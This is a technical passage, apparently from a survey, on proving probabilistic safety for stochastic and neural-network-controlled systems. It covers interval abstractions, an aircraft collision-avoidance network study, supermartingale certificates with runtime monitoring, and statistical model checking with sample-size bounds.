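*StocHy* (Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate, 2019) compares the two methods on a model of the temperature and carbon dioxide level in a room. The requirement is that both quantities stay within a safe range for 45 minutes, or three time steps of the model. The table gives the guaranteed error of each method, where 1 means that the bound rules out no value of the probability. For the interval method, the error is the largest gap, over all starting cells, between the highest and lowest probability of meeting the requirement.

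| Cells | Error, representative points | Seconds | Error, intervals | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1 | 51 | 0.236 | 87 |
| 1,089 | 1 | 78 | 0.174 | 388 |
| 2,304 | 1 | 166 | 0.121 | 1,553 |
| 3,481 | 1 | 946 | 0.098 | 3,623 |
| 4,225 | 0.900 | 3,314 | 0.089 | 4,855 |

Intervals take longer but are far more precise for the same number of cells. Their error falls only in proportion to the width of the cells. If this trend continued, an error of 0.01 would require about 340,000 cells for a system with just two variables and three steps.

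The advantage of intervals grows with the time horizon. The error bound for representative points increases by the same amount at every step, and that amount depends on where the density changes fastest. In the experiments of *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019), this error kept growing with the number of steps, while the interval method kept the error from exploding. Intervals also work for requirements without a deadline. In another StocHy example, a controller switches between two modes to reach one region without first entering another. The abstraction had 2,410 states and took 27 minutes, and its largest error was 0.21. Part of this error came from cells that lie only partly inside one of the two regions. The lower bound on success has to count such a cell as outside the goal, while the upper bound counts it as inside.

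Cauchi and colleagues also report results for up to 12 continuous variables. The 12-variable model had 8,190 states, took almost six hours, and gave an error of about 0.00000005. Each variable follows the same equation as the vehicle, and all of them must stay between −1 and 1 forever. A normally distributed disturbance can be arbitrarily large, so every step carries at least a small fixed chance of leaving the safe set, and the probability of staying inside forever is 0 for any number of variables. The tiny error shows that the tool's upper bound is also almost 0, which is correct. But the error is weak evidence that a few thousand cells would be enough for 12 variables when the true probability is further from 0 or 1. Cauchi and colleagues attribute the small error partly to the system pulling every variable back towards the centre.

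Other tools handle the computational load differently. Abate, Blom and colleagues (2022) report in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* that AMYTISS spreads the work over graphics processors, while SySCoRe can first replace the system with one that has fewer variables and then divide that into cells. SySCoRe's error does not grow linearly with time. In the same report, which covers a 2022 comparison of tools, they judged tools for stochastic systems to be at an early stage of development compared with tools for systems without probabilities.

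### Neural networks that choose actions

So far the controller has been a simple formula. If a neural network chooses the actions instead, it may choose different ones at different points in a cell. Testing many points can't rule an action out, because the network might still choose it at a point between them. Network verification tools solve this by calculating bounds on the network's output for all inputs in a cell.

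A tiny network shows how this works and why the bounds can be loose. Suppose a cell contains every input x from 0 to 0.2. One neuron outputs x, another outputs 0.3 − x, and the network brakes if their sum exceeds 0.4. The sum is always 0.3, so the network never brakes. But if we bound each neuron separately, the first output is between 0 and 0.2 and the second is between 0.1 and 0.3, so their sum could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. These bounds are too loose to rule out braking because they ignore that both outputs depend on the same x. If we cut the cell in half, the same calculation gives a sum between 0.2 and 0.4 in each half, which rules out braking.

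Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, combine such bounds with an MDP. The verification tool first finds the set of actions that the network might choose in each cell. If only one action is possible, the cell keeps it. Otherwise, the method assumes the worst of them. It also assumes the worst about where the system lands. Each action has a few possible outcomes i with probabilities pᵢ, and each outcome can take the points of one cell to several other cells. The method gives the whole of pᵢ to the most dangerous of these:

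risk(cell) = max over possible actions of Σ pᵢ · (highest risk among the cells that outcome i can reach)

Cells that overlap the unsafe region have risk 1. Because each approximation can only overestimate the risk, the calculated risk is never below the true risk in the model.

Both assumptions become less pessimistic as the cells shrink, but making every cell small would be wasteful. Katz and colleagues start with one large cell and split it only where more than one action is possible. This puts small cells along the boundaries between the network's decisions and leaves large ones elsewhere. To save calls to the verification tool, they first run the network at a cell's corners, since different actions there are enough to show that the cell needs splitting. While calculating the risks, they also split a cell if the same outcome could lead from it to places with very different risks.

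### The aircraft collision study

Katz and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or hold off when another aircraft approaches. The networks are loosely modelled on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that stores its advice in a large table. A neural network can replace the table and needs about a thousandth of the storage. Each of the nine possible previous pieces of advice has its own network. Each network has four inputs: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It has five hidden layers of 25 neurons and about 3,000 parameters in total.

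The requirement is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. In each one-second step, the other aircraft accelerates upwards, accelerates downwards or keeps its speed, with equal probability. The pilot responds to advice one second late, and 20% of the time accelerates in the opposite direction to an instruction.

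Before trying the full model, Katz and colleagues fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed at 90 feet per second downwards. The table gives the highest proven bound on the risk across all cells, 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally.

| Where the method splits cells | Cells (millions) | Minutes | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| only where several actions are possible | 0.34 | 3 | 1.0 |
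| also where the risk of landing places differs by over 0.5 | 0.69 | 4 | 1.0 |
| the same, by over 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.372 |
| the same, by over 0.005 | 8.9 | 26 | 0.0305 |
| the same, and where the risk of actions differs by over 0.005 | 12 | 106 | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same networks and aircraft model, so the bound of 1.0 means only that the cells are too large to prove the networks safe. An upper bound on the risk can establish that a requirement holds if the bound is low enough, but it cannot establish that the requirement fails. Using the smallest cell size everywhere would have required 236 million cells, about 20 times as many as the most precise calculation used.

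Analyzing the full model took about ten days on nine processor cores. It gave a bound of 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight, and 0.0605 for the worst starting point, where both are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each starting point they tested. The simulated risks were somewhat lower than the calculated ones and were highest in the same places, which suggests that the bounds are reasonably tight. Simulations cannot replace the bounds, because a dangerous starting point might lie between the tested ones, while the bounds cover every starting point in the model's continuous range.

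The 6% bound on the risk applies to an encounter that is already under way, not to a whole flight. It assumes that the two aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in 40 seconds, that the other aircraft does nothing to avoid a collision, and that the pilot often does the opposite of what the network advises. Katz and colleagues call their model of the aircraft's response conservative and planned to test others. The method also revealed an error in how they had generated the networks' policy, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

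### Learned policies and larger networks

Bacci and Parker developed a similar approach for policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) summarises the main steps. In 2020, Bacci and Parker built finite MDPs to find starting regions from which a network-controlled system stays safe for a limited time. A 2021 paper by Bacci and others proved safety for an unlimited time, but without probabilities, by enclosing all reachable states in flat-sided shapes. In 2022, Bacci and Parker studied policies that choose actions at random. If such a network brakes with probability 0.6 at one end of a cell and 0.8 at the other, no single probability describes the whole cell, so they used interval MDPs and used samples to refine the cells.

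Gross and Spieker note that these methods do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons. Their own method uses only the network's outputs, so the network can be of any size. It starts from an environment with finitely many states, runs the network in each state that the policy can reach, and builds a Markov chain from the resulting action probabilities. One of their policies, for a video game about climbing a building, has two layers of 1,024 neurons. Its Markov chain had 40,960 states, and the calculation took 22 minutes and gave a collision probability of 1. A quicker calculation, which assumed that the policy always takes its most probable action, gave 0. In another game, where the policy has to avoid obstacles, the probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84.

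This method requires a discrete environment. If someone rounds the position of a real vehicle to the nearest 10 centimetres, the method checks what the network does at the rounded positions but not in between. The cell-based methods cover all the points in between, but they have to analyse the network itself. Katz and colleagues point out that the tools for this analysis work best on small networks with simple structures. They also do not expect their method to work for a network whose input is an image, because the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

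### Networks that interpret camera images

A small greyscale image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions. Dividing each dimension into just two intervals would give 2^10,000 cells, a number with more than 3,000 digits. It would also be hard to tell which of these cells contain images that a camera could take.

A different approach leaves the images out of the model. Engineers run the network on test images with known answers and count how often it gives each answer in each true situation. These counts form a confusion matrix, whose frequencies become transition probabilities in the model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) applies this method to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The paper replaces the camera and the network with probabilities from confusion matrices, which makes the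 model small enough for probabilistic model checking.

Suppose an aircraft has drifted towards the left edge of a taxiway. A network detects the drift in 90% of test images from this position and classifies the aircraft as centred in the other 10%. The aircraft corrects its course as soon as the network detects the drift, but leaves the taxiway if the network misses it in three consecutive frames. If errors are independent from frame to frame, the probability of leaving is 0.1³ = 0.001.

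Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so if glare or a worn line causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Suppose the network is wrong with probability 0.8 after an error and about 0.022 after a correct answer. It still makes errors on 10% of all frames, so its confusion matrix doesn't change. But the probability of three errors in a row is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, which is 64 times as high as it would be if the errors were independent.

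Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look less safe than it is. If the specification required the network to make no errors in 100 frames, the probability of meeting it would be about 0.00003 with independent errors and 0.097 with clustered ones. The direction of the mistake depends on the specification, so an engineer cannot correct for it with a general safety margin.

One remedy is to add the network's previous answer to the state, just as one can add the number of failed checks to the agent's state. The chain then gives the correct value of 0.064. This requires test data from continuous video, because shuffled images do not show which errors follow one another. It also requires that one previous answer be enough. If the glare lasts all afternoon, the state may also need to include the weather.

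An interval MDP can cover clustered errors without modelling their cause, but only if its intervals contain the error rate after every possible history. An interval of 0.08 to 0.12 might reflect the uncertainty in the average error rate, but it gives a risk of at most 0.12³ ≈ 0.002, far below the true 0.064. Covering every history here requires an interval of 0.022 to 0.8, which raises the bound to 0.8³ = 0.512. This is eight times the true risk, but it holds however the errors cluster, provided that the error rate never exceeds 0.8.

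## Proof certificates based on supermartingales

One can prove a limit on a risk without calculating the risk. For the four-state agent, giving each state a suitable number V is enough.

| State | V | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.05 | 0.28 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.048 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.19 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0195 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| U | 1 | 1 |

V is never negative, it equals 1 in the unsafe state U, and it does not rise on average in any state. These facts prove that an agent starting in W ever reaches U with probability at most 0.05. The exact probability is 27/587, or about 0.046.

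### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a sequence of random values whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above the present one. A gambler's money behaves this way if they play only fair or unfavourable games, and so does V along a run of the agent.

After n steps, the expected value of V is still at most 0.05. Since V is 1 in U and at least 0 elsewhere, the probability of being in U after n steps is no greater than this expected value, so it is also at most 0.05. The agent never leaves U, so the probability that it has entered U within n steps is at most 0.05 for every n. If a system can leave its unsafe states, the same argument works once we stop each run at its first unsafe state.

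The general result is Ville's inequality, which Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give for a supermartingale M that starts at 1 and is never negative:

Pr(M ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ, for every δ between 0 and 1

Dividing V by its starting value of 0.05 gives such a supermartingale. It reaches 20 in U, so δ is 1/20.

Checking the table takes a few multiplications per state and does not depend on how the numbers were found. The exact risks are the lowest numbers that satisfy the conditions, so no certificate can have V(W) = 0.04. A table with V = 1 in every state always passes but proves nothing useful. A poor choice of value in one state can also make the check fail for a correct bound in another. With V(C) = 0.03, for example, the expected next value from W is 0.055 and the check fails, although the risk from W is below 0.05.

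### Safety, reaching a goal, and both together

Different conditions on V prove different requirements. In all three cases below, V is never negative and s is the starting state.

| Requirement | Conditions on V | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter an unsafe state | at least 1 in unsafe states; does not rise on average in the others | the risk is at most V(s) |
| Reach the goal | falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 in every state outside the goal | the system reaches the goal with probability 1, in at most V(s)/ε steps on average |
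| Reach the goal without first being unsafe | at least 1 in unsafe states; falls on average by at least ε in every state that is neither unsafe nor a goal | the probability of success is at least 1 − V(s) |

Functions of the first kind are called stochastic barrier certificates. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) traces the underlying rule to a 1965 paper by Kushner. Functions of the second kind are called ranking supermartingales. Their values cannot keep falling forever because they cannot go below 0, so a run must eventually reach the goal. For example, setting V(W) = 3, V(C) = 2 and V = 0 in both final states proves that the agent always stops. The expected next values are 2.24 from W and 0.57 from C, so V falls by at least 0.76 per step, and the agent stops after at most 3.9 steps on average (the exact average is 2.9).

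The third kind combines the two arguments. The V in the opening table already qualifies, since it falls by 0.002 in W and by 0.0005 in C. The agent therefore finishes its task safely with probability at least 0.95.

In an MDP, a proof that covers every policy needs the condition to hold for every action. If the agent can also wait in W, waiting leaves V at 0.05. That is enough for safety, so the risk is at most 0.05 under every policy. But the reach-avoid proof fails because V does not decrease while the agent waits. It fails correctly, since an agent that waits forever never finishes.

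### The vehicle without cells

A formula for V can cover infinitely many states at once. For the vehicle with x′ = 0.8x + w, let V(x) = x⁴, which is at least 1 everywhere outside the lane. The mean of w is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so the expected next value is

0.4096x⁴ + 0.1536x² + 0.0048

Near the centre of the lane this is higher than x⁴, so V is not a supermartingale. No other function could give a useful bound for unlimited time, because this vehicle eventually leaves the lane with probability 1. A proof for a limited number of steps, however, allows the expected value of V to rise a little. Inside the lane it rises by at most 0.0148 per step, so a vehicle that starts in the centre leaves the lane within ten steps with probability at most 0.148.

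The true probability is below 0.015, so this bound is at least ten times too high. The grid of representative points needed about 19,400 cells to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 over the same ten steps. The certificate needed no grid, and a reader can check it by hand.

Other functions can certify other requirements, such as reaching a target region. With V(x) = x², the expected decrease in V per step is 0.36x² − 0.04, which is at least 0.05 wherever the vehicle is more than half a metre from the centre. A vehicle that starts 0.9 metres out therefore gets to within half a metre with probability 1, in at most 0.81/0.05 ≈ 16 steps on average.

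### Requirements on whole infinite runs

For omega-regular properties, the certificate is a set of functions on the product of the system and an automaton. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy use deterministic Streett automata. A Streett automaton has a list of pairs (A, B) of sets of states, and it accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often.

In 2024, the same three researchers published a certificate for requirements that hold with probability 1. For each pair, it needs a function V that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

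- in states that are in A but not in B, V falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0;
- in states of B, V may rise on average, but by no more than some fixed M;
- in all other states, V does not rise on average.

If a run visited A infinitely often but B only finitely often, V would have to fall forever after the last visit to B, which is impossible because V cannot go below 0.

The 2025 paper extends this to probabilities below 1 by adding a safety certificate V₀. The conditions for the pairs need to hold only inside a chosen region I, and V₀ gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving I. Every run that stays in I satisfies the requirement, apart from a set of runs with probability 0, so the satisfaction probability is at least 1 minus the value of V₀ at the initial state.

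The two-state automaton used earlier for `G (checking → F done)` is a small example. It accepts a run only if the run is in "clear" infinitely often, which corresponds to one Streett pair in which A contains all states and B contains the clear ones. Let I contain every product state except U/pending.

| Product state | V₀ | V₁ |
|---|---|---|
| W/clear | 0.02 | 0 |
| W/pending | 0.05 | 3 |
| C/pending | 0.02 | 2 |
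| D/clear | 0 | 0 |
| U/clear | 0 | 0 |
| U/pending | 1 | 0 |

V₀ does not rise on average in any state. V₁ falls by at least 0.76 in the two pending states of I, and rises by at most 1.4 in the clear ones. The agent starts in W/clear, so it satisfies the requirement with probability at least 0.98 (the exact probability is 0.982).

The theorem applies to any Markov chain, with finitely or infinitely many states, whose transition probabilities do not change over time. It also gives upper bounds, because if a requirement fails with probability at least p, it holds with probability at most 1 − p.

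*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* appeared within weeks of this work, and each of the two papers presents its certificate as the first of its kind. It starts from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and asks more of the safety function. That function has to fall by at least ε on average at every step within the region, and its change in a single step has to stay within an interval of length M. In return, the bound is exponential. If the function starts at −η and staying below 0 keeps the system in the region, the probability of success is at least

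1 − exp(−8ηε/M²)

In the paper's example, a point on a line moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step and gets stuck if it passes 100. With η = 8, ε = 5/32 and M = 1, the exponent is −10. The point therefore returns to 0 or below infinitely often with probability at least 0.9999.

### Does a certificate always exist?

A proof method is complete if every true claim of the relevant kind has a proof. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy show that a suitable region I always exists. It can be chosen so that the probability of staying in it equals the satisfaction probability if the Markov chain is finite, and comes as close to it as desired if the chain is infinite. Their proof uses the fact that whether the automaton accepts a run does not depend on any finite beginning of the run. If we recalculate the satisfaction probability after each step, it tends to 1 on runs that satisfy the condition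 and to 0 on the others, except on a set of runs with probability 0. The region can then consist of all states where this probability is above a small threshold.

They illustrate the approximation with a gambler who wins a dollar with probability 0.51, loses one with probability 0.49, and has to stop at 0. Starting with 10 dollars, the gambler goes broke with probability (49/51)¹⁰ ≈ 0.6703 and otherwise becomes richer without limit. To bound the probability of going broke from below, one sets a ceiling and takes all amounts below it as the region. The distance to the ceiling falls by 0.02 dollars per step on average, so a gambler who never reaches the ceiling must go broke. One then bounds the probability of reaching the ceiling from above. Ceilings of 50, 100 and 200 dollars give lower bounds of about 0.62, 0.66 and 0.6702 on the probability of going broke.

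A certificate needs functions for the Streett pairs as well as a suitable region, and those functions may not exist. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) give the example of a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on a fair coin, but has less than an even chance of winning each bet while in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually goes into debt for good, but the expected time until the gambler first goes into debt is infinite. According to *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026), the Streett function exists only if the expected number of visits to A before B is finite. Here A is the set of amounts at or above 0 and B is empty, so the expected number of visits is infinite and the requirement has no certificate of this kind, even though it holds with probability 1.

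Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues closed this gap in May 2026 with a different set of conditions. For each pair (A, B), they add a region J inside I and outside A, from which a return to A is uncertain. The conditions are:

- from every state in J, the probability of ever returning to A is at most some fixed number below 1;
- from every state in I, the run will with probability 1 visit B, visit J or leave I at some later step.

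If these hold for every pair, the satisfaction probability is at least the probability of staying in I forever. In the casino, J is the set of debts. If the gambler wins with probability 0.45 while in debt, the chance of getting out is at most 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82. Each visit to debt has at least an 18% chance of being final, so the gambler escapes infinitely often with probability 0.

Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues prove that such regions exist for every Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities, whatever its state space. If the satisfaction probability is 1, the regions can prove that. If it is positive but below 1, they can prove a bound within any ε > 0 of it.

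Turning the regions into checkable functions also requires a complete rule for proving that a system reaches a set with probability 1. The rules the paper uses cover only state spaces whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as whole-dollar amounts. The result therefore gives complete certificates for the casino, but not for the vehicle, whose positions form a continuum.

### Searching with polynomials

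One way to find a certificate is to fix a template, such as the polynomial V(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x², and have a program search for the coefficients. The conditions have to hold in infinitely many states, but theorems from algebra turn them into a finite system of equations and inequalities for the coefficients, which a solver can handle. This requires that polynomials describe the system and that the expected next value of V have an explicit formula, as it did for the vehicle.

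The table gives results from the two 2025 papers. In the first four rows, the gambler wins with probability 0.51, as before, and starts with 10 dollars in the first two rows and 50 dollars in the next two.

| System and requirement | Degree | Proven range | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler: is broke infinitely often | 2 | 0.380 to 0.671 | 9 |
| the same | 5 | 0.621 to 0.671 | 88 |
| Gambler: reaches 100 before falling below 10 | 2 | 0.610 to 1 | 5 |
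| the same | 5 | 0.807 to 0.880 | 59 |
| Point on a line: returns to 0 or below infinitely often | 1 | at least 0.9999 | 27 |
| Point on a line: is at some time at or below 0, and at some time at or below 100 | 1 | at least 0.9999 | 172 |

The exact probability in the third and fourth rows is about 0.828. The upper bounds in the first two rows are tight because Abate and colleagues used an exponential function for them instead of a polynomial.

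The methods in both papers can also search for a controller and its certificate at the same time. Abate and colleagues did this in under 13 seconds for each of five tasks. In the other paper, the search for a controller to push the point towards 0 against a random drift took between 0.4 and 47 seconds, depending on the requirement.

All of these systems have a single variable. The run times show that the search works on small problems with rich requirements, but they don't help much in predicting how long it would take for a vehicle with four variables. A degree-5 polynomial has 6 coefficients in one variable and 126 in four.

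### When the search fails

The tool behind the 2025 Büchi certificate returns "Unknown" if the solver finds no certificate. The requirement may be false, or it may be true but need a polynomial of higher degree. There may be no certificate of the chosen kind at all, as in the lending casino, or the solver may have run out of time.

A failed search could wrongly suggest that a claim is false. In the gambler example, suppose someone wants to prove that the gambler goes broke with probability at least 0.5. The best bound that Abate and colleagues report for degree 2 is 0.380, so a search with a degree-2 template would probably fail. A degree-3 template gives a bound of 0.545 and proves the claim in ten seconds.

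To show that a requirement fails, one needs a certificate for its opposite. For example, the upper bound of 0.671 disproves the claim that the gambler goes broke with probability at least 0.7. If the searches for both certificates fail, the question stays open. Increasing the degree may settle it, but Abate and colleagues warn that the decision procedures need so much computation that pursuing arbitrarily tight bounds is often impractical.

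### Learning a certificate and checking it

Neural networks can represent many functions that low-degree polynomials cannot. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes a method that trains a network as the certificate and then proves that it satisfies the conditions. The learner and the verifier work in a loop:

1. The learner draws sample states and trains the network until the conditions hold at those states.
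2. The verifier uses the full model to search the whole state space for a state where a condition fails.
3. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is a certificate.

A second network can learn the controller in the same loop. The proof depends on the verifier and the model, not on how well the networks are trained, so a badly trained network only causes more rounds or an unsuccessful search.

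Abate's verifier is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be true. The solver checks the formula for "there is a state where the condition fails", and any solution is a counterexample. Another way to cover the whole space is to check that the condition holds with a safety margin at grid points close enough together that it cannot fail between them.

This second method can again require a large grid. In the earlier proof that the vehicle comes within half a metre of the centre, V(x) = x² and the expected fall in V is 0.36x² − 0.04. Within the lane, this fall changes by at most 0.72 per metre. Outside the goal it is at least 0.05, so checking one grid point proves the condition for all positions within 0.05/0.72 ≈ 0.07 metres of it. Eight points cover the rest of the lane. If the goal is to come within 0.35 metres instead, the fall can be as small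 as 0.0041, and the lane needs about 115 points. With that many points per variable, a system with four variables would need about 175 million.

This grid still has an advantage over the one in an abstraction. The condition checked at each point covers only a single step, so the error doesn't build up over a long run, and the spacing can be wide wherever the margin is large. But a network whose output changes steeply needs a finer grid. The expected next value, which for x² depends only on the mean and variance of w, is also harder to compute for a network. One usually has to divide the possible disturbances into cells as well and use the highest value in each.

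Researchers have used neural networks to prove termination, reachability, stability and reach-avoid properties. In 2026, Abate, Contro and colleagues found no method that learns certificates for omega-regular properties from data.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning may already produce functions that can serve as certificates. Many of its methods estimate a value function, which gives the total reward a policy can expect from each state, with later rewards multiplied by higher powers of a discount factor γ below 1. As a run approaches a reward, that reward is discounted less, so the expected total rises. Subtracting this total from its highest possible value gives a number that falls, as a certificate's value must.

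For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step in a final state, and γ is 0.9. The total is 10 in D and U, about 7.45 in W and about 8.56 in C. Subtracting each total from 10 gives V = 0 in the final states, V(W) = 2.55 and V(C) = 1.44. The expected value of V after one step is lower, at 1.72 from W and 0.48 from C, so this V proves that the agent stops with probability 1.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* proves that the same idea works for Streett pairs. The policy receives a reward of 1 in B, and also in every state from which it will certainly never visit A or B again. The theorem makes three assumptions about the policy:

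- it starts in a region I and never leaves it;
- from every state in I, it reaches a rewarded state with probability 1;
- from states in A outside B, the expected time until this happens is below one common limit.

A user may not know from which states the policy will never visit A or B again. An alternative reward scheme avoids this problem by giving a positive reward in B and a penalty in A outside B. It requires a common limit on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B, and a large enough reward relative to the penalty.

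Both theorems assume that the policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and show that its value function will then pass the check. The proof that a trained policy satisfies the requirement comes from passing the check, not from the theorems.

The experiments used a 20 × 20 grid of cells with walls, in which a robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and slips sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, the researchers tested one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. All the good policies gave valid certificates and none of the bad ones did. Checks with PRISM confirmed that the good policies satisfied their requirements with probability 1, while the bad ones did so with probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83.

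The researchers calculated these value functions exactly by solving linear equations, which is possible only because the grid is finite. A learned value function for a continuous system would be approximate and might violate the conditions in some states, so a verifier would still need to check it. The researchers leave continuous systems to future work. The method also covers only requirements that hold with probability 1, so it could not give the agent's bound of 0.95.

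### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A certificate is valid only for the model used to check it. In the agent's table, V(W) = 0.05 leaves a small margin for error in the model. The condition still holds if the probability of moving from W to U rises to about 0.022 and the probability of staying in W falls correspondingly. Above that threshold, V rises on average in W, and the proof no longer applies.

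Giacobbe and colleagues designed a monitor that watches a single run of the deployed system and raises an alarm when the evidence against the certificate is strong enough. One rise in V is weak evidence, because V can rise by chance. The monitor therefore keeps a running total that works like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the certificate. It starts at 1. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, and after the step it updates the total:

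new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ · score)

The score is the amount by which the change in V exceeded the certificate's limit, divided by the largest amount by which it could have fallen below that limit, so the score is never below −1. As long as the certificate's condition holds, the expected score is at most 0, so the wealth is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long it runs.

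Their example is a robot that approaches a target in steps of 0.01, starting from a distance of 10. In the model, it slips backwards by the same amount with probability 1/4. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 per step on average. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. With a constant stake of 1/2, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If a slope raises the actual slip probability to 1/2, the wealth takes about 50 steps on average to reach 100, compared with more than 2,000 if the probability rises only to 0.3.

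At a slip probability of 0.3, the distance falls more slowly than the certificate states, so the alarm would be correct. However, the robot still moves forward by 0.004 per step on average and will reach its target as required. The absence of an alarm also proves little, because the theorem limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the monitor detects a violation. In tests on existing certificates, Giacobbe and colleagues found that the monitor detected local violations better when its stakes gave more weight to observations that were recent or from nearby states.

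The monitor has to observe the system's state at fixed intervals and know in advance how far V can fall in one step. It works best if V changes gradually, as the robot's distance does. The agent's V jumps from 0.05 or 0.02 to 1, so the strongest evidence against the certificate is the unsafe act. That act multiplies the monitor's wealth by at most 50, so a monitor with a 1% limit on false alarms might not raise an alarm even then.

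## Estimates from sampled runs and models learned from data

Most of the methods so far need the system's transition probabilities, or at least equations for its behaviour. An operator who has neither can use statistical model checking, which means running the agent many times and counting how often it meets a requirement. To estimate the probability of `F≤10 unsafe`, one starts the agent in W, lets it take up to ten steps, and records a 1 if it enters U and a 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of these results. The runs can come from the real system or from a simulator. A simulator has to store only the current state, so it can handle the twenty copies of the agent whose trillion joint states make exact calculation difficult.

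### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability and p̂ the fraction of k independent runs that enter U. By Hoeffding's inequality, p̂ is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2kε²), and the same limit applies to its being too low. Together,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

The right-hand side is at most δ if

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so k is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. This number does not depend on the number of states. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it.

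In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method sound if its 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. Hoeffding's inequality gives sound intervals but uses more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and needs about 9,700 runs for the same error and confidence.

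Many tools use methods that are not sound. One example is the interval in most textbooks, p̂ plus or minus a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k). The agent's true risk of an unsafe act in a ten-step run is about 0.046, so 50 runs are all safe with probability 0.095. When that happens, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0. A supposed 95% interval therefore misses the true risk at least 9.5% of the time here. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same 50 safe runs goes from 0 to 0.071, which includes the true risk.

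Stopping early can also make a sound method unreliable. If the operator recalculates the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, the sample is more likely to end when the estimate happens to be misleading. Budde and colleagues therefore advise fixing the number of runs in advance, or allocating part of the permitted error probability to a rough first estimate and then calculating how many more runs are needed.

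### Testing a limit

An operator who only wants to know whether the risk is below a limit often needs far fewer runs. Younes and Simmons, who wrote one of the original papers on statistical model checking, used a sequential test developed by the statistician Abraham Wald. The test compares two values on either side of the limit, such as 0.09 and 0.11 for a limit of 0.10.

The test keeps a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better 0.11 explains the results than 0.09 does. An unsafe run multiplies it by 0.11/0.09 ≈ 1.22, and a safe run by 0.89/0.91 ≈ 0.98. If the ratio reaches 20, the operator concludes that the risk is above the limit. If it falls to 1/20, the operator concludes that the risk is below it. (Wald's own stopping points for 5% errors, 19 and 1/19, are slightly less strict.)

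If the true risk is 0.09 or less, the ratio is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the true risk is 0.11 or more, the same argument applies to the inverse of the ratio. The operator can therefore check the result after every run without weakening either guarantee.

With the agent's risk of 0.046, the test takes about 250 runs on average. A limit of 0.05 requires the two values to be much closer together. With values of 0.046 and 0.054, the test takes about 4,000 runs. If the true risk lies between the two values, the test still stops, but neither guarantee applies.

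### Rare failures

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁴, as in Dalrymple's formula for harm. If the risk were exactly 10⁻⁴, the probability of n runs without a failure would be (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ. This drops below 0.05 at n = 29,956, so an operator needs about 30,000 failure-free runs to claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10⁻⁴. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would require about 3 billion runs.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true risk is half the limit, it completes 30,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The operator cannot discard a failed attempt and start again, because a bad system would pass after enough attempts. A test that permits one failure needs about 47,400 runs. Estimating a risk of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% takes almost 4 million runs.

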